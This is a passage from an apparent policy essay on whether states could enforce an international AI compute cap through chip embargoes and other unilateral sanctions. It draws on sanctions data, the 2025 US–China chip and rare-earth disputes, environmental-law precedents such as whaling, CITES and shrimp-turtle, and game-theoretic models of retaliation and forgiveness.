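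Economic damage is easier to measure than political success. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a complete trade ban reduces trade between the two sides by 73 per cent and a partial one by only 10 per cent. Partial bans reduced trade more when several states imposed them, but the effect varied among those states. After the 2014 sanctions on Russia, for example, the measured effect on trade ranged from a clear fall for Canada to a rise for Portugal. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025), which covers trade up to 2023, still found a relatively small average effect on Russia's trade with the countries sanctioning it. By early 2023, China and India were buying about three quarters of Russia's crude oil exports, up from about a quarter in 2021, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues quote.

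Existing datasets of sanctions include none for breaking an AI agreement, and most of their cases involve a large state and a smaller one. The United States was the main sanctioning state in nearly half of the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected. Bhattathiripad and Veetil find that in the median trading relationship, breaking off trade would cost one country more than four times as large a share of its economy as it would cost the other. Between China and the United States, the ratio is about 2.3 to 1. The success rate of a third comes largely from cases against weaker countries, so it may overstate the chances of a government that threatens an equal.

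### How strong is the leverage from AI chips?

Advanced chips may be an exception to these averages, because so few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make most of the high-speed memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model leaves out this kind of dependence, because it divides each economy into 50 industries and treats suppliers of an industry's products as interchangeable, so a chip ban could do more damage than you would expect from chips' share of trade.

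But a single government controls only part of this supply chain. The United States has tried to extend its control through export rules that apply to American technology abroad, but the legality of those rules is disputed, and the United States still needs help from officials in other countries to enforce them. An embargo also leaves B with the chips it already owns. It only prevents B from adding more, so it does very little harm in the first month, though the harm grows each year.

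Smuggling reduces the loss further. Estimates of how many AI chips smugglers brought into China in 2024 range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

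The target can also develop substitutes. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, and Huawei sells AI chips that are less capable than Nvidia's best but don't depend on a US export licence. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, finds that slow escalation and weak enforcement let targets adapt when they might otherwise have complied. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a US policy institute (CNAS 2019), likewise recommends doing major damage at the start, before the target can adjust. The United States has done roughly the opposite with chips, tightening its controls in steps since October 2022. Those controls may have slowed China's military progress somewhat, but they have also given it several years to prepare for a complete ban.

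This means chip leverage tends to shrink as A uses it. If A uses it for minor quarrels, B will invest in replacements, and A will have less to threaten with when B breaks the cap. A could save it for serious breaches, but B might then doubt that A will ever use it.

### China's answer in 2025

China showed in 2025 how much damage retaliation can do. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and many electronic devices. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. It issued licences slowly, and in May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

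The United States retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London, China agreed to speed up the licences and Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July.

The next round was larger. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced new controls that covered more rare earths and reached foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Exports for making the most advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. When he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, the two sides agreed to a truce that suspended both China's October controls and the US ownership rule for a year.

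Neither government was enforcing an AI agreement, but the episode is the best available evidence about A's calculation. Washington withdrew a measure it had justified on national security grounds about a month after introducing it, because the retaliation threatened American factories. A Chinese official could reasonably expect the same if the United States imposed sanctions over a disputed training run. An American official could answer that China backed down too, and that carmakers have been looking for other sources of magnets ever since. Rare-earth leverage, like chip leverage, declines as buyers find other suppliers.

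### Can a safety penalty also be a bargaining chip?

US policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had used the H20 controls in the negotiations. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

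Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund Nvidia's research. But a government deciding whether to break an AI agreement would conclude from this history that Washington may relax its chip controls if offered enough in return. B might expect an embargo but also expect to bargain it away in a year. If that halved the loss in the earlier example from 300 to 150, B's expected loss would fall from 144 to 72, and B would break the cap even though it still thought sanctions were 80 per cent likely.

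The opposite problem, which gets less attention, is that B may expect sanctions even if it complies. Sanctions deter only if compliance avoids them. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A will cut off its chips for commercial or military reasons whatever B does. If B breaks the cap, the overall chance of losing the chips is 0.6 × 0.8 if monitors catch it, plus 0.4 × 0.4 if they don't, which comes to 64 per cent. Breaking the cap therefore raises B's risk by only 24 percentage points, and the added expected loss is again 0.24 × 300, or 72. B gains little by complying, even though A looks tough.

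China has some reason to expect US pressure whether or not it complies with an agreement. CNAS (2026) notes that China has been a primary target of US economic measures for five years, even while Washington was seeking a trade deal. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips continued this pattern. A Chinese negotiator would want to know which restrictions the United States would lift if China signed a cap and kept to it.

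Mixing safety with trade can make A's threat more believable, because A loses less by carrying it out if its companies profit from an embargo or its generals want one anyway. But A then has less reason to lift the embargo when B complies, and Iacoviello lists a credible commitment to remove sanctions after compliance as one of the three conditions for success. A could strengthen that commitment by publishing in advance what would trigger the embargo and what would end it, and by keeping those chips out of trade talks. It could also require C's consent before either of them relaxes the penalty, though this would make the penalty harder to lift even when there are good reasons to do so.

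### When the target doesn't want the chips

A threat to withhold something has little force if the target isn't buying it. By late 2026, about a year after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese demand for it was weak. The Chinese government had been steering companies towards domestic chips since 2025, when it discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H20. The H200 was also no longer close to Nvidia's best chip.

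American chips may still have value as leverage, even though demand for the ageing H200 was weak. Chinese companies may have wanted more H200s than their government would let them buy. They were also renting newer chips in data centres abroad, which they presumably wouldn't have done if domestic ones were good enough, and Washington thought this access valuable enough to restrict in November. The weak demand is more safely read as a sign that Beijing has been willing to accept slower AI development now in order to depend less on the United States later. For an embargo meant to enforce a cap, that willingness matters more than the quality of Huawei's chips, because it suggests that China would tolerate considerable hardship before giving in.

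### Training takes months and sanctions take years

Even a believable embargo may come too late. The largest training runs typically last a few months, and smaller ones can take only days. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 100,000 chips could perform B's 1.4×10^25 FLOP in about four days. A would barely have time to send the required demand for compliance before B finished the model.

Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions cases lasted 2.4 years on average, counting from the first threat. About half ended within a year, but many of those were trade disputes or threats that the sender dropped. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, measures that began in the 2010s and have since ended lasted 2.7 years on average. That average will rise as the measures still in force end.

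Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months and reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. An embargo of average length would therefore last several times longer than that lead. B could train a model in violation of the cap, use it to build a better one and negotiate an end to the sanctions with both already running. A's threat can affect the first model only if B believes it before training begins.

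A could shorten the delay by supplying chips in small batches and releasing each batch only after monitors had reported on the previous one. A pause in supply would then start to hurt B within weeks, and B couldn't stockpile chips. B would probably object that A was treating it as a suspect from the first day, and would have one more reason to build its own chips.

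## What has unilateral enforcement of shared agreements achieved before?

The closest precedents are environmental disputes in which governments used their own penalties to uphold a shared rule or goal, usually by restricting access to their markets or airports. The United States did this over whaling, Taiwan's trade in rhino horn and tiger bone, and shrimp nets that drown sea turtles. The European Union did it over airline emissions. Under a convention on wildlife trade, a treaty body recommended penalties and member countries imposed them.

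### Whaling and the Pelly Amendment

The Pelly Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1971, lets a cabinet secretary certify to the president that people from a foreign country are weakening an international fishery agreement or, since 1978, an agreement on endangered species. The president then has 60 days to tell Congress how he will respond. He may now ban any or all imports from that country, as far as trade law allows. The secretary has to show only that the conduct "diminishes the effectiveness" of the agreement, not that anybody broke a rule.

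That low bar mattered in 1974. The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under a 1946 convention, had allowed a total of 5,000 minke whales for the season, but Soviet ships took 4,000 and Japanese ships 3,713. The limit did not bind either country because both had filed objections, as the convention permits. According to a contemporary account in the Environmental Law Reporter, they had reportedly calculated that hunting the whales to extinction and then converting the ships would be more profitable than continuing with low catches. The Commerce Secretary certified both countries. President Gerald Ford imposed no ban, and both accepted the commission's limits for the following season.

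Neither country had broken an obligation, so the United States could not have defended an import ban as a countermeasure. The same was true in 1996, when the United States certified Canada after Inuit hunters killed two bowhead whales. Canada had left the commission in 1982, as NOAA (1996), the US ocean agency, acknowledged in its announcement.

The threat of American sanctions worked best while Japan still fished in US waters. Under a 1979 law, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, certifying a country over whaling automatically halved its fishing quota within 200 miles of the US coast. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling from 1986, Japan objected again. But its boats were catching large amounts of fish off Alaska, and in 1984 it agreed to give up commercial whaling by 1988 if the United States didn't certify it. Conservation groups sued, arguing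 that the law made certification compulsory. In *Japan Whaling Assn. v. American Cetacean Soc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Secretary of Commerce could choose whether to certify.

The deal saved many whales. *Recent Applications Of United States Laws To Conserve Marine Species Worldwide* (Duff, 1996) reports that Japan caught about 2,000 minke whales on its last expedition before the halt and about 300 a year afterwards. It caught the 300 under a clause that lets each government issue permits for scientific research, and critics called this hunt disguised commercial whaling.

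By then the United States had lost its leverage over fishing, because it had been reserving the fish off its coasts for American boats. When the Commerce Secretary certified Japan over its research whaling in 1988, Japan had no quota left to cut. The Japanese scholar Kazuo Sumi called the fishing sanction "purely symbolic" in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (1989). The president could still have banned Japanese imports but didn't. In December 1995 the Commerce Secretary certified Japan again, because it planned to raise its research catch to 440 whales. Japan answered that the convention allowed research, and the president again imposed no ban.

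Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as research. Japan cancelled the programme, then withdrew its consent to further cases of this kind and started a smaller programme the next year.

The best-known count of the Pelly Amendment's effects is by the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz. According to Duff's summary, Charnovitz reviewed fourteen certifications between 1971 and 1994, found one that led to trade sanctions, and put the success rate of Pelly threats at 58 per cent. That is well above the rate of about a third in the best-known study of sanctions in general. Eight successes out of fourteen would be 57 per cent, so he must have left out some cases or counted threats that never reached certification. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Japan promised to stop commercial whaling,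 which is a success if a promise is enough, but only a partial one if Japan had to stop killing whales.

Later enforcement achieved less. In 2014 the Interior Secretary certified Iceland for exporting whale meat despite the international ban on trading it, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Interior Certifies that Iceland's Commercial Whaling Undermines International Wildlife Conservation Treaty* (2014). President Obama chose diplomatic pressure, and Iceland went on hunting fin whales. The campaign group Humane Society International notes that the United States has never imposed trade sanctions over whaling. Each certification without sanctions gives whaling countries less reason to worry about the next.

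### The 1994 ban on Taiwan's wildlife products

The one ban in Charnovitz's count concerned rhino horn and tiger bone, which many people in East Asia used in traditional medicine. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) prohibits commercial trade in both. In June 1992 its Standing Committee, a smaller group of governments that acts for members between their main conferences, told Taiwan to end its part in the rhino trade. In 1993 the committee asked members to consider tougher measures of their own against Taiwan, China and two other consumers, up to a ban on wildlife trade.

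That September the US Interior Secretary, Bruce Babbitt, certified China and Taiwan. In November President Bill Clinton listed what each should do and set a deadline of March 1994. American and CITES delegations made three visits to check progress. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Rhinoceros and Tiger Trade*, Clinton (1994) announced no ban on China because it had gathered up much of its stock, burned some of it in public and prosecuted dealers. He banned imports of wildlife products from Taiwan because it had located only a third of the stocks that its traders had registered in 1990, and its parliament had not passed the amended wildlife law.

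The United States was punishing Taiwan for undermining CITES, a treaty Taiwan could not join because most states don't recognise it as a state. The import ban carried about as little legal risk as such a ban can. Taiwan did not belong to the GATT at the time, so the ban broke no GATT promise to it, as DeSombre observes in *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy*.

The ban was also small, covering about $25 million a year in goods such as coral jewellery and snakeskin shoes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Imposes Ban on Taiwan Wildlife* (1994). That was less than a tenth of one per cent of Taiwan's exports. The ban took effect in August 1994, and Clinton lifted it in June 1995, after Taiwan amended its law. American experts trained Taiwanese officers in the following year, and Taiwan built a forensic laboratory modelled on an American one. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Taiwan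 Helps Protect Endangered Species* (1996) reported a "marked absence" of rhino and tiger products in Taiwan's shops, and Babbitt said that "we now know" such sanctions work.

Babbitt was assessing his own work, but Taiwan did change its law and its policing, and the timing fits. The lost $25 million can hardly be the whole reason. This was the first US sanction against Taiwan for any reason, and Taiwan depended on the United States for its weapons and much of its trade, so the signal probably mattered more than the money. The training also helped, and nobody can say how much Taiwan would have changed with the training alone.

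Clinton's decision to spare China drew immediate criticism. The South China Morning Post's *US embargo on Taipei under fire* reported that Michael Day of the Tiger Trust, a conservation group, had accused him of letting the biggest consumer of tiger products off the hook. Clinton could cite the Standing Committee, which the week before had noted China's progress "with satisfaction" and expressed concern about Taiwan. He also had much bigger matters to settle with Beijing that spring, including whether to renew China's normal trade terms. Both may have influenced his decision.

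### Shrimp nets and sea turtles

Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles. US rules that took full effect in 1990 required American boats in specified areas where many turtles died either to fit a turtle excluder device, a trapdoor in the net, or to limit how long they towed their nets. Later rules required the device at all times, with limited exceptions, wherever trawlers were likely to meet turtles. American shrimpers complained that foreign rivals escaped the cost. Section 609, a law passed in November 1989, required the State Department to seek agreements with other countries and, from 1991, to ban shrimp imports from those that did not protect turtles. DeSombre found that almost all US environmental sanctions began this way, with benefits for some American industry as well as the environment.

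The government first applied the law only to the Caribbean and western Atlantic, where countries had three years to adjust. An environmental group, the Earth Island Institute, sued, and in December 1995 a US court ordered the government to apply it worldwide. About 70 countries then came under the law, and those outside the original region had about four months to adjust.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. None of them had promised the United States to use the device. CITES bans trade in sea turtles but doesn't regulate nets, and there was no global agreement on conserving the turtles, only a regional convention for the Americas from 1996 (Musto and Redgwell, 2017). The United States was therefore applying its own standard to pursue a goal that the complainants accepted in general terms.

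In the WTO Appellate Body's 1998 report, the United States won the principle and lost the case. Turtles counted as an exhaustible natural resource, which trade law lets a country protect, even though many of them lived far from American waters. But the United States had applied its law unfairly:

- It demanded a programme essentially the same as its own, whatever the local conditions.
- It shut out shrimp caught with excluder devices if the country as a whole had no certificate.
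- It had negotiated seriously in the Americas but not with the complainants, and had given them far less time.
- It refused certificates without a hearing or written reasons.

The United States kept the law but applied it differently. Under new guidelines in 1999, it accepted any programme "comparable in effectiveness" and gave governments a chance to respond before a refusal. American officials offered technical help and joined talks on turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. In 2000 those talks produced a memorandum of understanding, a political commitment to protect turtles and their habitats. More than thirty states have since signed it, including all four complainants.

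Malaysia sued again, arguing that the United States should have concluded a binding agreement before restricting imports, and lost. In its second report (2001), the Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously but did not have to reach an agreement, since otherwise any government in the talks could have vetoed the ban by refusing to sign. The ban could stay as long as the United States kept up "ongoing serious good faith efforts" (quoted by IATP, a US trade policy institute).

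The import ban therefore survived, and the State Department still certifies shrimp-exporting countries every year. Some countries adopted the device to keep their American customers. It is harder to tell how many turtles this saved, because a crew can pass inspection with the device installed and then tie it shut at sea.

In the shrimp-turtle dispute, the WTO could rule on the US penalty even though no body could rule on the four Asian governments' turtle policies, and the United States changed its conduct when it lost. A dispute over AI chips would lack this advantage, because the United States can now stop such a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges.

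### Charging foreign airlines for carbon

From 1 January 2012 the EU included aviation in its emissions trading system, under which companies must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rule covered the whole of every flight that took off or landed in the EU, whoever operated it. An airline flying from San Francisco to London had to account for its emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic too. Airlines received most of their allowances free at first. Those that didn't comply faced a fine of €100 a tonne and, ultimately, a ban from European airports.

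Governments agreed in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol that rich countries should limit aviation emissions through ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. After more than ten years without a binding global scheme, the EU imposed its own rules, but offered to exempt incoming flights from any country that took equivalent measures.

American airlines and their trade association sued in London, and the English court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which upheld the scheme in *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011). It reasoned that an aircraft on the ground at a European airport is within European jurisdiction, so the EU may set conditions for using that airport, even if they depend partly on what the aircraft did elsewhere. The National Law Review's *EU ETS to Cap Aviation Greenhouse Gas Emissions* lists customary law and the Chicago Convention among the rules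 the court found the scheme did not infringe. However, the court rejected the Convention claim because the EU itself is not a party, and that reasoning does not answer an objection from a government that is a party.

Other governments did not feel bound by a ruling from the EU's own court. Before the scheme had much practical effect, *Aviation and Emissions Trading* (Switzer, 2012) cited press reports of trade war fears. China forbade its airlines to take part without official approval and held up dozens of Airbus orders. India told its airlines not to hand over emissions data. In February 2012 more than twenty governments, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and listed possible reprisals. The US Congress passed a law that let the Transportation Secretary prohibit American airlines from complying, and President Obama signed it in November.

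The EU had already backed down two weeks before Obama signed, when the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" on charging for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, officially to give ICAO time to agree on something better. The EU has continued to charge for flights within Europe, but it has extended the exemption for most long-haul flights more than once.

In 2016 ICAO's members adopted CORSIA, a scheme under which airlines buy carbon credits to offset part of the growth in emissions from international flights. Joining is voluntary for states until 2027, when it becomes compulsory for most of the large aviation countries. CORSIA is much weaker than the European rule because airlines pay only for emissions above a baseline and can buy cheap offsets from elsewhere.

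European officials often say that their pressure produced the global deal, and the timing supports them: ICAO moved faster between 2012 and 2016 than it had in the previous fifteen years. Opponents could answer that they agreed only once the threat was gone. I don't think the dates prove either side right, partly because Europe had only suspended its threat and could still have revived it.

### How CITES came to suspend trade

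CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, entered into force in 1975 and has 185 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). It contains no clause on sanctions. If the treaty's secretariat finds that a party isn't applying it properly, the party must reply, and the conference of all members may then recommend whatever it thinks fit. Each party may also adopt stricter trade rules than the treaty requires.

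CITES members used those two provisions to create a penalty. In 1985 their conference recommended that all members refuse Bolivia's export permits unless Bolivia improved its controls. Later decisions made this a regular procedure. Under one resolution, a CITES body or member that notices a problem informs the secretariat. If the secretariat can't resolve it, the Standing Committee may consult the country concerned and then recommend that all members suspend trade with that country in the species at issue. In more serious cases the suspension covers every listed species.

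A recommendation isn't legally binding, and each importing country still acts under its own law. Most comply anyway, partly because it takes little effort. Customs officers already ask for a CITES permit with each shipment, so they only have to stop accepting permits from one country. The recommendation also solves the problem C would face over A's embargo, because importers all get the same advice at the same time and don't have to work out for themselves who is right.

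In recent years, perhaps two or three dozen countries have been under suspension at any one time, many of them for a single species. Thailand passed a new conservation law within a year of having its wildlife trade suspended in 1991. Italy, a rich country and a large importer of reptile skins, faced a suspension in 1992. In 2018 the Standing Committee found that Japan was breaking the treaty by landing sei whales from the high seas and selling the meat. Japan agreed to stop and avoided a suspension. Two months later it announced it was leaving the whaling commission, and it has since hunted whales in its own waters, where the rule on high-seas catches doesn't apply.

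Mexico's case shows how quickly the penalty can produce a written plan. Mexican fishermen illegally catch the totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for a high price in China, and their nets drown the vaquita, the world's rarest porpoise. On 27 March 2023 the secretariat recommended suspending all commercial trade with Mexico in listed species. It withdrew the recommendation on 13 April because Mexico had submitted a better plan. The trade magazine World Fishing reported in May that no outsiders had yet seen the plan.

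The United States was not satisfied and certified Mexico under the Pelly Amendment in May 2023, when fewer than ten vaquitas were left, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Statement from the Interior Department on a Pelly Certification* (2023). President Biden then decided against sanctions. He ordered high-level talks, offered training and asked for a progress report within a year, according to Mexico News Daily's *US holds off on Mexico vaquita sanctions*.

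Members can also protect their suppliers. The CITES secretariat recommended suspending Cambodia's exports of long-tailed macaques, which laboratories use for research, because five of the country's six breeding centres had reported more births than seemed biologically possible (Mongabay, *CITES Secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade*, 2025). The Standing Committee rejected the proposal. *CITES sides with industry*, by the campaign group Rise for Animals, quotes a claim that importing countries did most of the blocking. If C depended on B's AI services, it might also vote to protect B.

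### Power, talks and fairness

Relative power fits these outcomes fairly well. The United States imposed its one Pelly ban on Taiwan and spared China. The EU had a favourable judgment and a rule that applied equally to European airlines, but it faced the United States, China and India together, which could hurt Airbus more than the EU was willing to hurt their airlines. Iceland fits less well. The United States could easily have damaged the economy of a country with fewer than 400,000 people, but chose not to over whale meat. A powerful state also has to care enough to act, and Iceland was a military ally.

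The clarity of the rule also seems to matter, though these cases can't separate its effect from that of power. Nobody argued that CITES allowed commercial trade in rhino horn, and an inspector could look for it in a shop. Japan could cite a research clause to defend its whaling, and American threats did little to stop it from 1988 onwards, but by then Japan also no longer depended on American fishing grounds. B could use its reading of "training" much as Japan used the research clause.

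Shrimp-Turtle gives the best evidence on negotiation, because the goal, the law and the main complainant stayed the same between the two rulings. The United States changed how it treated other countries, and a ban that had been unlawful became lawful. A could easily copy two of those changes. It could accept another method that limits B's models equally well, such as a lower cap that excludes generated data, and give B a hearing and written reasons before stopping sales. However, the WTO judged only whether the ban was fair, and these steps might not make B comply.

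Equal treatment helped enforcement less than one might hope. The EU treated every airline alike and still had to retreat, while the United States got most of what it wanted from Taiwan despite treating it differently from China. However, the United States lost its first shrimp case because it treated countries unequally, and unequal treatment was the best argument critics had against the Taiwan ban. Equal treatment matters more when the penalty needs help from other countries, because they have to believe that the rule will also apply to the state enforcing it.

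### Could the same methods enforce an AI agreement?

Most of these penalties cost little, and the targets gave up little by complying. Taiwan's government could crack down on the tiger bone trade without weakening its army or its main industries. A government that sees advanced AI as the key to its military and economic future would give up far more. The aviation case was the only one that affected a strategic industry, and the only one in which the targets organised against the penalty and won. The states imposing penalties did no better in the disputes over the Iran snapback and New START, where national security was at stake.

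The environmental cases also moved slowly compared with an AI training run, which can be over in days. Taiwan had more than two years between the first CITES warning and the American ban, and governments could use that time to send inspectors, draft laws and train police.

Successes are probably over-reported too. Much of the evidence for the Taiwan case comes from the administration that imposed the ban, and campaigners for stronger sanctions have an interest in citing it. A government may also announce a plan to get a penalty lifted and then do little, which is easy to miss when the penalty ends with the announcement. But some successes go uncounted, because a private warning that stopped a country from issuing whaling permits might leave no public record.

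## Do sanctions without accepted authority help or harm cooperation?

Some of the countries that gave in to these penalties might have changed course without them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that governments generally keep their treaty promises and that their failures to do so are rarely deliberate. A government usually signs a treaty after its departments have argued over the text, often for years, so the final version reflects much of what it wants. Officials then follow the rules out of routine, because they don't have time to keep reassessing whether compliance is worthwhile.

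Chayes and Chayes didn't claim to have proved this. They pointed out that nobody can measure compliance across all treaties, because it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they thought most apparent breaches came from unclear wording, governments lacking the means to keep their promises, or reforms that take years. Sanctions do little about any of these, and Chayes and Chayes also considered them costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

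One example from Chayes and Chayes could support either side. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union place certain radars only on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not object. It then built another near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes regard this as the only clear breach among the many that the United States alleged, and some observers thought the United States had encouraged it by not objecting earlier. But in another case, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos it was modifying, which made them harder to monitor. The two governments settled that matter by writing a clearer rule into their next treaty.

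### Do states only keep the easy promises?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but question what this proves. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, hears about the same number of mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own orchestras now play easier music. Similarly, states may comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. The second US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

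Downs and colleagues call a treaty *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Their model has two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and promise each other equal cuts. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs for a set number of periods. The threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper treaties should need longer punishments wherever cheating becomes more tempting as a treaty becomes stricter.

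In this model, a punishment deters cheating only if the cheat loses at least as much as it gained, however little harm it did. Under the law of countermeasures, however, the size of a penalty depends mainly on the injury. If B gains a lot from an overrun that harms A only slightly, an embargo large enough to deter B may be too large to be lawful.

The historical evidence is less clear-cut than the model. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which several governments deliberately broke. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for instance, was 20 per cent larger than announced. But they also list two American aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, when the limit was 33,000. The United States defended those by citing a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, so the case seems closer to B's argument about "training" than to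 plain cheating.

The oil tanker example is stronger. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships discharged many times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so crews no longer had to pump oily water overboard. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and the port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Better information and the threat of a penalty both contributed, and the rule had also become much easier to check.

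A cap of 10^25 FLOP would be a demanding commitment, because GPT-4 probably exceeded it already, whereas governments might comply perfectly with a cap of 10^30 for years without it restraining anyone. So Downs and colleagues are probably right that some government will eventually want to break any cap worth having, and that goodwill won't be enough to stop it. B's dispute over data generation, however, is the kind that Chayes and Chayes describe. A can't always tell such a dispute from cheating, because a government that was cheating would also say that the wording was unclear.

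### Excluding violators from benefits

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that the debate about enforcement has relied too much on the image of a police force. International law mostly works by shutting a violator out of something it values, a method they call outcasting. Under the rules of the Universal Postal Union, for example, if one country refuses to carry another's mail, others may stop delivering its mail, which requires no force.

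A promise to sell chips fits this method well. Under a compute cap alone, B's only benefit is A's restraint, which A can withdraw only by exceeding the cap. Adding a right to buy chips gives B a benefit that A can suspend without training an oversized model.

But Hathaway and Shapiro find that most arrangements of this kind require a ruling first. They classify them by whether members must take part or may choose to, whether someone has to rule on the breach, whether the penalty is of the same kind as the breach, whether it must be proportionate, and whether only the injured state may act. These choices allow 32 combinations, and they found real examples of eight. Only one of the eight involves states other than the injured one without a ruling, and it requires them to take part. None is an embargo that C may choose to join, with no ruling and no fixed limit. The survey wasn't exhaustive,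 and the US penalties over whaling show that states do act without a ruling. But the US imposed those penalties under its own law, because the whaling treaty provided no such penalty.

Hathaway and Shapiro give good reasons for requiring a ruling. A ruling makes it harder to use a breach as a pretext, settles what the agreement's terms mean and slows retaliation. It also makes the target less likely to treat the penalty as a new offence and answer it in kind. Without a ruling, the sanctioning state would have to provide these safeguards itself, and the target has little reason to trust it to do so.

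Exclusion also works only on a state that still has something to lose, and a complete embargo removes B's main material reason to stay in the treaty. Small states can rarely use exclusion against large ones. In a dispute over online gambling, a World Trade Organization arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua bought more than half of its imports from the United States, and had not used this right when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote.

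### What one misreading does to tit for tat

Even if each state wants the agreement to last, retaliation can destroy it by accident. Suppose states A and B decide every year whether to keep to the cap, and each copies what the other did the year before, a strategy game theorists call *tit for tat*. If both start by complying and neither ever makes a mistake, both comply forever.

Now suppose A misreads B once:

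- In year 1 both comply, but A thinks B has cheated.
- In year 2 A exceeds the cap in reply, while B, which saw A comply, keeps to it.
- In year 3 B retaliates for year 2, while A returns to the cap because B kept to it.
- In year 4 A retaliates for year 3, and so on.

The two states take turns cheating until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake may restore cooperation by luck, or it may leave both cheating every year until the next mistake.

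To see where this leads, let *e* be the chance of a misreading in any year and *p* the chance that a state complies this year. Its partner complies next year if it correctly sees compliance or mistakes a breach for compliance, which has a probability of

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Each state's chance of complying therefore falls every year towards one half. With a 1 per cent chance of error, it falls to about 75 per cent after 34 years and 57 per cent after 100. With a 10 per cent chance of error, it falls to about 76 per cent after only three years. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of error. That is true in the long run, but an AI treaty may not last a century, so better monitoring would still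 be well worth having.

Forgiveness repairs most of the damage. If each state ignores an apparent breach with probability *g*, the long-run chance of compliance becomes

p = [g + (1 − g)e] / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2e)].

If two states each let one breach in three go unpunished, each will comply about 98 per cent of the time when the error rate is 1 per cent, and 86 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

Too much forgiveness encourages cheating. Suppose mutual compliance is worth 6 a year to each state, cheating a compliant partner is worth 8, and mutual cheating is worth nothing. If a state forgives cheating with probability *g*, a partner that always cheats gets an average of 8*g* a year, which is less than the 6 from mutual compliance as long as *g* is below three quarters. If compliance is worth only 1 and cheating 3, *g* must be below one third. A computer study, *Forgiver triumphs in alternating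 Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), likewise found that quick recovery from mistakes was essential but that others could exploit forgiveness when cooperation wasn't valuable enough.

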